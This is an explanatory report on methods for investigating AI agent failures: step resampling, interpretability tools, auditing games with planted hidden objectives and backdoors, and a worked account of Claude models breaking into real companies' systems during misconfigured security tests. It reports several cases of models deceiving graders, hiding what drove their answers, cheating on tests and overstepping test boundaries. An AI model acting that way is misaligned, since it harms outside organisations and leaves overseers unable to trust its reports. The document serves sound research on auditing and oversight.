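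The study covered two agents, both built on Qwen models with the same scaffold. It also depended on automatic tests of success, which are available for coding tasks but not for many others. Someone investigating a wrong medical answer would first have to write a rule for recognising wrong answers.

### Four ways to measure a step's effect

When an investigator resamples one step, the later steps can make new random choices, reuse the random numbers from the original run, or repeat their original actions. Mahale shows that these options can lead to very different conclusions about which step mattered.

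| Effect | What the later steps do | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal total effect | Choose again with new random numbers | The step's influence, mixed with chance in all later steps |
| Total effect with randomness held fixed | Choose again with the original random numbers | The step's influence, including through later steps |
| Direct effect | Repeat their original actions | The step's influence without any change in later steps |
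| Mediated effect | Not a separate test | The part of the influence that passes through later steps |

Each of the first three effects is the average outcome after the change minus the outcome of the original run. The mediated effect is the total effect with randomness held fixed minus the direct effect.

Mahale's example is an artificial chain of four steps, each of which produces a 0 or a 1. Steps 1 and 3 are inert, meaning that nothing they do can affect the outcome. Step 2 is a retrieval, which returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. Step 4 is a tool call that copies the retrieval 90% of the time and writes the opposite value 10% of the time. The outcome is

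y = 0.5 × retrieval + 0.5 × tool call

The software draws a random number between 0 and 1, and step 4 copies correctly if the number is below 0.9. In the original run, the number was 0.77 and the retrieval returned 1, so the tool call copied the 1 and the outcome was 1.

The **marginal total effect** can give an inert step and the decisive step the same score. Suppose the investigator resamples step 1, which is inert, along with every later step. The retrieval now returns 0 half the time, and the tool call usually copies it. The average outcome falls from 1 to 0.5, so the effect of step 1 is −0.50. If the investigator instead starts resampling at the retrieval, which is the decisive step, the effect is also −0.50.

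Steps 3 and 4 also have matching scores. The retrieval now stays at 1 because it came earlier, and the tool call runs again and copies it 90% of the time. The average outcome is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, so both steps have an effect of −0.05. Mahale proves that the scores match within each pair on every possible run of this chain, so more reruns would not separate them.

With **randomness held fixed**, the steps after the resampled one reuse their original random numbers. If the investigator resamples step 1, the retrieval returns 1 again and the tool call copies it again, so the outcome is still 1 and the effect is exactly 0. If the investigator resamples the retrieval, the random number 0.77 makes the tool call copy whatever the retrieval returns. The outcome is then 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the average is 0.5 and the effect is −0.50. This measure distinguishes the retrieval, which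 determined the outcome, from step 1, which had no effect on it.

**Direct and mediated effects.** To find the direct effect of the retrieval, the investigator resamples it but makes the tool call write 1, as it did originally. The outcome is then 0.5 or 1, with an average of 0.75, so the direct effect is −0.25. Subtracting this from the total effect of −0.50 gives a mediated effect of −0.25, so half of the retrieval's influence went through the tool call.

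| Step | Marginal total effect | Total effect, randomness fixed | Direct effect | Mediated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inert | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 3. Inert | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

### When zero does not mean harmless

Holding randomness fixed can also miss a step's influence. On about one run in ten, the original random number is 0.9 or higher, and the tool call writes 0 if the retrieval returns 1 and writes 1 if it returns 0. The outcome is 0.5 either way, so the retrieval's total effect is exactly 0. Its marginal effect is also 0 on these runs.

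The retrieval still matters, because resampling it while keeping the tool call at its original value changes the average outcome by 0.25. The total effect is zero because the direct and mediated effects are equal and opposite. They cancel exactly here only because the two parts of the outcome have equal weight, which Mahale chose deliberately as the worst case. Slightly unequal weights would make the total effect small instead of zero, which could be just as misleading, while very unequal weights would make it large enough to notice.

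An investigator who measures zero effect for a step should check the direct effect, the original random number, and how often resampling changed the action before ruling the step out. If the tool call always copied the retrieval, resampling it would produce the same action every time, so the measured effect would be zero even if the step mattered.

The estimate of the direct effect also needs care because it can depend on behaviour the agent would rarely show. In the example, the test makes the tool call write 1 even when the retrieval returns 0, which the agent would do only 10% of the time. Mahale recommends reporting how plausible the forced actions were, separately for the reruns in which the resampled step changed.

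The share of a step's effect that is mediated can be a misleading summary of the results because it can exceed 100%. Mahale changes the example so that the outcome is 0.2 times the retrieval minus 0.8 times the tool call. The retrieval then has a direct effect of −0.10 and a mediated effect of +0.40, for a total of +0.30, so the mediated share is 133%. Something similar could happen in a loan application if a retrieved document supports approval but also causes a later check to raise a warning. In the specification, Mahale therefore asks companies to record the direction of each effect and how often a derived figure was undefined.

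All these results come from artificial chains that Mahale built. They show that an investigator can get the wrong answer in these ways, but not how often this would happen with a real agent. Mahale also designed an experiment to test whether the steps that monitoring tools highlight are the ones that cause an agent's decisions. The experiment needed a live system in a regulated business, which Mahale did not have access to.

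### Where the outcome became inevitable

Resampling an early step also lets every later step go differently, so an irrelevant early step can appear to have an effect. To avoid this error, *Causal Agent Replay* selects the last step at which resampling still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain. Shah calls this step the point of commitment because resampling after it no longer prevents the failure.

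Mahale applied this rule to 60 runs of the four-step chain, and it selected the tool call every time. But with randomness held fixed, the retrieval had the largest total effect in 52 of those runs, and the tool call had the largest in the other eight.

Both answers are reasonable, since the first shows where the outcome became inevitable and the second shows which step's own choice made the difference. They also suggest different repairs. If an agent retrieves an old leaflet and then writes the wrong dose to a database, the first answer is the database command, where a final check could still have stopped the mistake, and the second is the retrieval. A report that names only "the step that caused the failure" could mean either one, so it has to state which question the investigator asked.

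Neither rule works well for failures that need two mistakes. Suppose an agent loses data only if it both chooses the wrong folder and skips the backup. If the investigator keeps either mistake and resamples the other step, the resampled step looks almost fully responsible, so the two measured effects add up to far more than the total effect.

Shah's tool can divide the responsibility with Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a total among contributors. It measures how much each step adds to the probability of failure, both when the other mistake is already in place and when it isn't, and takes the average. In Shah's artificial test, the figures imply that each of the two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when resampled. Keeping the first mistake raises the probability of failure from 9% to 30% if the second step is resampled, and from 30% to 100% if the second mistake stays.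 The average increase is

(0.21 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.455

The second step gets the same score, and the two steps together account for the full 0.91. The number of combinations grows quickly with the length of the run, so the tool tests only a sample of them. Its estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, with about 0 for a third, irrelevant step.

Shah's results, like Mahale's, come from artificial chains with known causes. Shah's demonstrations also use mock tools that return prepared results. The method doesn't cover tools with real side effects, which excludes many of the agents that investigators most need to examine.

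### Checking the replay and the tools

An intervention is informative only if the restored agent is in the same situation as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states from a benchmark in which tools sometimes fail at random, then ran a fixed series of actions from each state. Five copies restored from the same state always agreed. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

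The saved states had identical hashes, but none included the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail. Once the researchers also saved and restored that position, every copy matched the original. The final task result was the same throughout, so comparing only final results would not have revealed the problem.

Experts should compare an unchanged replay with the original run, not just with other replays. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no existing method, including Shah's, for which this measurement had been reported in the form they want. Shen and colleagues, however, checked each replayed step against the recorded output and the list of changed files, and dropped any run that did not match. They could reconstruct 74% of the runs they tried. The rest printed values that changed every time.

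Investigators also have to decide whether to change only what the agent is told or the outside world as well. Suppose an agent saves the wrong dose to a database at step 3 and reads it back at step 8. Correcting the conversation just before step 8 shows how the agent responds to better information, but the database still contains the wrong dose. To measure the full effect of the mistake, investigators have to go back before step 3 or correct both the conversation and the database.

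The scaffold may cause an unexpected result by altering a command after the model has written it, for example by mishandling quotation marks. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) tested attribution methods on 102 failures that people had labelled. A language model that read each whole trace blamed the agent's model for 97 of them, because a trace does not normally show what each piece of software between the model and the tool received. Resampling doesn't solve this, since the altered command is not a separate step to resample. A rerun may succeed because the model happens to write a command that the scaffold doesn't damage, and the investigator would then blame the model's first choice. Before resampling, an investigator should compare the proposed command with the one that ran, if the log has both.

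### Explanations from the trace alone

Often nobody can rerun the agent, because the model is no longer available, the records are incomplete or reruns would cost too much. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti et al., 2026) describes a method that needs only the execution trace. The method is meant mainly for users, but it also produces a detailed report that an expert can check.

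The software first divides the user's request into separate requirements. For the painkiller question, these might be the maximum daily dose, the patient's age group and a source. At each step, a language model checks whether the agent is acting as if it has met a requirement and what evidence the trace contains for that. The method distinguishes outside evidence, such as a search result, from the agent's own statements. Every requirement marked as met must have a pointer to the place in the trace that supports it, and ordinary software rejects entries without a valid pointer.

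The report then labels any mismatch. If the agent finds a dose for children but none for adults and moves on to the database, the report marks the adult dose as something the agent treated as settled without evidence. A language model turns the report into a short explanation in plain language.

Vineis and colleagues tested the method on two benchmarks with three types of agent. Human and automatic graders both rated its explanations as more faithful to the trace and more complete than those of a language model that was simply asked to explain what the agent had done. The pointers also let a reader check a doubtful sentence without searching the whole log.

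But a report can be faithful to the trace without identifying the cause. The method does not check whether the agent's answer is correct, and its designers say that a mismatch does not by itself establish that a tool failed or that the agent's knowledge was wrong. If the agent copied the wrong dose from an old leaflet, the report would show a requirement with good external evidence and no mismatch. And if the agent did act without evidence at step 12, the trace cannot show whether waiting would have changed the result.

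For a user, such an explanation may be enough. An investigator can use it to decide which steps to replay first, though nobody has shown that this saves work. Shen and colleagues simulated a similar approach that first tested the step identified by GPT-6.1 Sol and then searched the rest of the run. The test confirmed the model's choice in only 40 of 940 searches, and the total work hardly fell.

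## Explaining what happened inside the model

Sometimes the step responsible for an unexpected result is a single model call. Suppose the trace shows that the current leaflet was in the context window, complete and legible, but the model still gave the maximum daily dose as 4,000 mg instead of 3,000 mg. It repeats the error in 90 of 100 replays. The scaffold and the retrieval store worked properly, so the investigator has to find out why the model gave the wrong dose.

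Six kinds of tools can help, and most depend on something that the designer has kept.

| Tool | What the designer has to keep or provide | Question about the wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The full written reasoning, saved with the answer | Did the model write that it was relying on memory? |
| Probe | Weights, the exact context window, labelled examples | Did the model register that the leaflet was the current one? |
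| Attribution graph | Weights, the exact context window, a trained set of features | Did the figure come from the leaflet or from training? |
| Translation into text | Weights, the exact context window, a translator trained for that model | What did the model's activity represent just before it wrote the figure? |
| Version comparison | Saved checkpoints (copies of the weights from different dates) | When did the wrong answer begin? |
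| Training-data search | Searchable data from every stage of training | Which documents give 4,000 mg? |

A company that rents its model can usually read the chain of thought at most, and has to ask the provider to do any further analysis of the model.

Probes, graphs and translations all work on activations, the numbers that the network computes at each layer for each token. A model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per layer produces about 1.3 megabytes of activations per token, or 13 gigabytes for a context of 10,000 tokens, so it is usually better to recompute them from the saved text and weights than to store them.

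### Reading the chain of thought

The tool that takes the least effort is checking the reasons the model wrote down. The investigator lists them, changes the input that each one refers to, and replays the call. If the model wrote that it was following the leaflet, changing the figure in the leaflet should change the answer.

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer, but the real cause can be missing from everything a model writes. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When they added a line of code to the system prompt that implied a reward for even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They warn that the behaviour is brittle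 on this prompt, but the comparison shows that investigators can catch such an omission by removing the suspicious input and running the model again.

In another case, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions for a task prohibited macros, a kind of programming shortcut. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program declaring that it had not. The model did not explain the line in anything it wrote, but a translation of its activations into text suggested that the line was there to mislead whoever graded the task.

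The problem may be getting worse. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a chain of thought mentions an old dose, the investigator can still test whether that dose affected the result, but the dose could have affected the result even if the chain of thought doesn't mention it.

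### Probing internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that looks for one property in a model's activations. To build one, the investigator collects prompts for which the answer is known, for example some with a current leaflet and some with an outdated one. The investigator runs them through the model, takes the activations h at one layer, and fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that the score

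w · h + b

is positive for current leaflets and negative for outdated ones. Applied to the failed call, the probe gives an estimate of whether the model had registered that its leaflet was current.

A positive score shows only that the information was there, not that the model used it. To test whether it did, the investigator can add a multiple of w to the activations while the model runs, a technique called steering. If steering towards "outdated" changes the dose, the property probably matters to the answer. Steering is crude, but it can be more effective than complex methods. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gives the example of Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model recognised when it was being tested.

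Labelled examples take time to collect, which is awkward during an incident. One alternative is to use the network's neurons, the individual units in its layers. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering the model, they worked about as well as trained methods.

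Another option is a lens, a formula that converts the activations at a middle layer into the words they make more likely. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably picks up the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. They ask readers to treat the result as preliminary, but they have released the code.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of how parts of a model's computation combined to produce one answer. Building one usually starts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few "features" that each tend to respond to a recognisable theme. Software then estimates how much a small change in each feature would have changed later features and the answer. The investigator keeps the strongest links and checks them, for example by switching off a feature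 and running the model again.

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic's testers asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different answer. It could have misread the result or deliberately hidden it.

The attribution graph supported a more ordinary explanation. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the question, before it called the tool. The final answer depended on both this early result and the tool's result, but more on the early one. In the painkiller case, the model may likewise have relied more on a remembered dose than on the leaflet. If so, a better leaflet would help little, and the developer would have to train the model to report when its memory conflicts with a source.

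This is a single case, and the company was examining its own model. An outside expert with the weights but no trained features would first have to train a sparse autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also note that the features can have unpredictable gaps, so they may not include the relevant concept.

### Translating activity into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a tool that produces a readable description of an activation. They call it a natural language autoencoder, and it consists of two modified copies of the model under investigation. One copy turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, on the assumption that a text which lets the second copy recover the activation must contain much of the same information. The researchers measure this by the share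 of variance explained,

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h is the original activation, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Their translators reached 0.6 to 0.8.

In the best example of an investigation with this tool, researchers studied why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the tool's translations referred to Russian well before the model answered, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They found the same early signs in four other conversations, each with a different language.

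The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated a foreign user's question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Retraining the model without them would test the cause more directly, but it would be expensive.

The translations are often wrong in detail. For a passage about Korean historical records, one translation named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. An investigator can check claims about the input against the log. No such record exists of the model's reasoning, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirm claims about it by other methods. In the rigged tool case, they read the translations and then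 checked them with the attribution graph.

The method also takes a lot of compute. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the translator generates hundreds of tokens for every activation, so nobody can run it on all of a long transcript. Translating only a sample of the activations can miss relevant information. In a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the model wrote fairly often that it suspected a test, but translations of 50 random tokens per answer revealed this suspicion less often than reading the answers did.

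Some translators, called activation oracles, answer specific questions about an activation instead. They are tempting for an investigator who already has a theory, but in tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, rewording the question changed their scores by up to 10%. The question itself can also lead an oracle to make up a plausible answer.

*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) presents a promising answer to the problem of false claims. Its tool writes example texts that should produce an activation similar to the one being investigated. An investigator can run each text through the original model and measure how similar the two activations are, which is impossible with a description. The tool recovered the hidden content of planted backdoors more often than searching a large collection of text did.

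### Comparing model versions

If the designer has kept checkpoints, the investigator can run the same prompts on them to find the first one that gives the wrong dose. If the fault persists once it appears, the investigator can search 64 checkpoints in six comparisons by halving the range each time. Each comparison needs many runs because the model's outputs are sampled and can vary between runs. A checkpoint of a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so all 64 would need about 9 terabytes, which costs little compared with training the model.

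Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model (one trained further on a narrower set of examples) with the same neuron in its base version. They used models with planted backdoors and other known faults, and the comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour from the weights. An ordinary update, like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic, is harder to examine because it changes many things at once.

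Comparing versions of a model is also useful after a repair. Shone and Dunlap examined models whose developers had tried to make them "unlearn" dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Similarly, training a model not to give a wrong dose could hide the error without removing it.

### Tracing an answer to training data

The simplest method is to search the training data for the painkiller's name near "4,000 mg". A match is weak evidence by itself, because a very large dataset probably contains both the right dose and the wrong one. The investigator should count how often each appears, and check whether the wrong figure was correct at the time of writing.

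Influence functions can find training examples that share no words with the answer. They estimate how training on each example would have shifted the weights, and whether that shift makes the answer more or less likely. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say this method requires white-box access, meaning access to the weights and training records, and note that scale and immature tools limit what is feasible. If the records are incomplete, a membership inference test can estimate whether a particular document was in the training data.

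The investigations described here relied on searching and reading the data, so designers should probably prioritize making it searchable. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also recommend hashing datasets and weights and recording which data went into each model. Without these steps, a search may cover the wrong version of the data.

### The 2025 auditing game

The natural way to test whether these tools help is to plant a fault and ask people who don't know about it to find the cause. Researchers call this an auditing game. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 they had trained to pursue a hidden objective.

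Researchers first trained a model on invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as an aversion to recommending a doctor. More training then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and hide why it did so. Its objective was to do whatever it had learned would score well with reward models.

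Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams searching for the objective found it. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. This fits the idea that access matters, but four teams are too few to establish it. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%, and the teams differed in skill as well as access. The researchers also couldn't test one tool at a time, because a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the search.

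Later researchers therefore replaced the teams with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. In a 2025 version by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the autoencoder's training data left out the Oxford documents. The autoencoder may have helped mainly by letting the agents search the training data indirectly.

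### The same game with translations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game in 2026 using their translation tool, trained only on generic text. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the 2025 game. The auditor won if it established that the model knew of its biases as documented flaws in reward models.

Agents with the translation tool and no training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Without the tool, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, translated activations from throughout the answer, and found phrases such as "known reward model biases" in the translations. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not what connected them.

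This is progress on a hard version of the task, but the agents still failed about six times in seven. They also benefited from a well-chosen layer. Translators trained just before the middle of the network picked up the underlying objective, while those trained two-thirds of the way through picked up only the separate habits. Someone investigating a new fault would not know in advance which layer to use.

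Searching the training data worked well when agents had access only to the first stage, which contained the Oxford documents. Agents with access to every stage did worse because they assumed the fault came from the later stages and looked mainly there. Designers should therefore label training data by stage, and investigators should search each stage separately.

### AuditBench

AuditBench is a broader test. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or agreeing with users who are wrong. They planted each behaviour using either documents that described it or conversations that showed it. They also trained every version not to confess, using a milder or a stronger method.

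The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the target and had at most one other tool. After each investigation it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The agent made 16 attempts on each target with each tool.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes many openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
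| Chat, plus a helper model that has the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus the same three methods without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat, plus reports from Petri, an automatic testing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't need the model's weights. Tools that use the model's internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, the models trained on documents with the milder concealment. They lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models with the stronger concealment. On the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

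The averages don't show how widely results varied between tools and behaviours. In one model, the agent found a hidden scepticism about laws regulating AI in 1 of 16 attempts by chat alone, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed it to features about regulation, and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle. No internal tool helped it find another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. But when the target wrote the user's messages, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour.

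The agent often failed to use the evidence its tools found. One target model cheated on programming tasks by writing in the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder turned up features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. With honesty steering, the agent instead followed false leads, because the steered models admitted to misconduct they had not committed. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap between what a tool finds and what an agent does with it may narrow as agents improve.

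In all these games, the auditor starts without knowing what the model does wrong, whereas an incident investigator starts with a complaint. Finding the behaviour is a large part of the work in AuditBench, and clever prompting is hard to outperform there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' results are closer to the investigator's problem. Their tool did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found, but it helped connect a behaviour with its cause.

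### Planting a fault before a real incident

A developer can use the same method to test whether its own staff, tools and records are ready. It copies the model in its product and trains the copy to have a fault it would worry about, such as giving a wrong dose. As a guide to how much data this takes, AuditBench used either 40,000 documents describing a behaviour or 6,000 conversations, half of them ordinary to keep the model normal in other respects. The developer then has to confirm that the copy shows the fault and that nothing else obvious has changed.

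The investigators should get what they would have in a real case: a user's complaint, a run identifier and the usual logs. Nobody on the team should know what the fault is or how it got there. Some cases should have a cause other than the training data, such as a leaflet that the scaffold cut short. Otherwise a team that always blames the training data will look better than it is.

The record of a drill should cover more than whether the team found the cause. A correct answer without supporting evidence may be a lucky guess, so someone should check the team's reasoning against what the developer did. The most useful result for the designer is a list of the records the team asked for and could not get. For example, the checkpoint from before the planted training may no longer exist, or nobody may be able to search the data from the first training stage. It is much better to learn this in a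 drill than in a real investigation.

To measure what one tool contributes, the developer can have AI agents investigate the same fault with and without the tool. People need a new fault each time, since they would remember the previous one. The developer should also plant faults in more than one way, because a tool that works well on models trained on documents may be useless on models trained on conversations.

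A team that can't explain a fault its own colleagues planted, with every record available, probably isn't ready for a real one. Success in such a drill is weaker evidence, because fine-tuning on a narrow topic tends to change a small and readable part of a model's activity, so a planted fault may be easier to find than one that developed gradually. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with natural ones.

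### When analysts get different explanations

Even an expert with full access to a model may produce an explanation that a colleague would not reproduce. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested this for circuits, which are subsets of a network's connections that are supposed to account for a particular behaviour. Mahale used GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 connections in the form studied, and a task in which the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

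To find a circuit, an analyst must choose, for example, how to disable a connection, how to measure the damage and how much of the network to keep. Mahale varied seven such choices, using only options from published software, and ran 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator, giving the part of the network responsible and whether the circuit was small or widely spread.

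Let N be the number of circuits and n_c the number that led to statement c. The probability that two analyses chosen at random lead to different statements is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Of all pairs of analyses, 73.2% disagreed. The largest group, 41.1% of the analyses, attributed the behaviour to a widely spread circuit in the early layers. The next largest, 28.5%, attributed it to a small circuit in the late layers. The choice of damage measure was the most influential, but 59.4% of pairs would still have disagreed if every analysis had used the same one.

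Much of this disagreement is about the size of the circuit, which depends heavily on the analyst's settings. Mahale also compared only circuits of the same size and asked only whether the early, middle or late layers were responsible, and the disagreement fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. By this fairer measure, the method does better than chance, but roughly one pair of competent analysts in four would still name different parts of the network.

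One possible defence is that different circuits might be versions of the same mechanism. Mahale checked this by comparing which test sentences each circuit got right. Two circuits agreed on about 60% of the sentences, but chance alone would produce almost all of that agreement. They scored 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The study covers one task and one model, which is tiny by current standards. More than half of the combinations produced no circuit, and these were unevenly spread across the measures of damage. Mahale plans to repeat the study on a second small model. Nobody yet knows whether the figure would be higher or lower for a large model.

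Mahale recommends that anyone who presents a circuit as evidence should list the defensible settings, run them all and report how many lead to the same statement. Even the loosest standard in the study required 80% agreement, and the most common statement reached only half that. This is good advice for an investigator's report too, but agreement is not enough because, as Mahale notes in the work on agents described earlier, evidence can be perfectly stable and still track the wrong thing.

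The investigator can also make a smaller claim, which is easier to test and probably depends less on the settings. To explain the rigged tool, for example, investigators needed only evidence that Opus 4.6 had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and two different methods provided it. They didn't need a full map of how the model does arithmetic.

### Readable neurons and practical tools

Interpretability researchers have long considered single neurons hard to interpret, because many seem to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. This overlap is the main reason researchers train sparse autoencoders, which are supposed to separate the unrelated responses.

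*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, late 2026) challenges that view by examining what each neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. In an open Llama model, one neuron fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron makes "John" more likely. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

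The interpretability company Goodfire reached a similar conclusion. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons can be described concisely and that their firing can be predicted. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by their co-author Cammarata, argues that ordinary flaws in early image models misled the field. With a better architecture and the same training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in one model's last layer were easy to interpret, whereas researchers had earlier found almost none.

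If this holds up, an investigator could start work on a new model without first training a sparse autoencoder. It does not solve Mahale's problem, though. Mahale's circuits were made of larger parts, but an analyst who can read every neuron still has to choose which ones belong in the explanation. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, so a single neuron is unlikely to have caused the wrong dose.

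Two leading interpretability teams have lowered their ambitions. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind stopped aiming to reverse-engineer models fully in 2025 and now prefers methods that it can test on a practical task. Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. The team has also used interpretability to look for the causes of real incidents, including Claude's break-ins during security tests.

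## A worked investigation: Claude's break-ins during security tests in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The disclosure led Anthropic to check whether Claude had ever done something similar, which is how it discovered the break-ins. Anthropic published its first account of them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

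The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They measure a model's hacking ability, so the models ran without the filters that normally block hacking. An outside company, Irregular, had built the exercises. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access without either company knowing.

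### The search

The review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and by the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude had gained access to a real organisation's systems. One incident involved four runs that attacked the same company, and the other two involved one run each, for a total of six runs, or about one in 23,500.

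In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package for its fictional target to install, and 15 real systems installed it. In the third, an unreleased research model lost contact with its target, searched for it, and broke into an unrelated company's application.

Anthropic had used AI agents to search the transcripts quickly, and the agents missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while collecting files for an outside review. The runs included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's systems.

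Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, according to the assessment it published on 9 September. These included training runs and many tests unrelated to security. Software first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

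That is reassuring, but finding four known cases is a weak test of a search. A search that missed a third of all cases would still find all four about 20% of the time. The people who designed this search also knew what those four cases looked like.

### How the explanation changed

Anthropic first described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a test.) In its chains of thought, Claude mostly described the systems it attacked as part of the exercise. Anthropic considered this belief arguably reasonable, since the prompt had said there was no internet access. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped when it recognised a real company.

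Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) revised this account a month later, and the September assessment revised it again.

| Date | Anthropic's explanation | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Mainly a misconfigured test, which misled the models | What the models wrote in their reasoning |
| 31 August | A security failure, plus "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm to complete a task | A preliminary review, with questions about what the models knew still open |
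| 9 September | A misconfigured test that exposed misaligned behaviour: biased reasoning and recklessness | Closer reading, follow-up questions, altered replays and some evidence from inside the models |

Anthropic still thinks the misconfiguration was part of the explanation, because the break-ins would not have happened if the tests had been sealed off from the internet. But it changed its view of how the models behaved once they had access. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

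### Checking what Mythos 5 wrote

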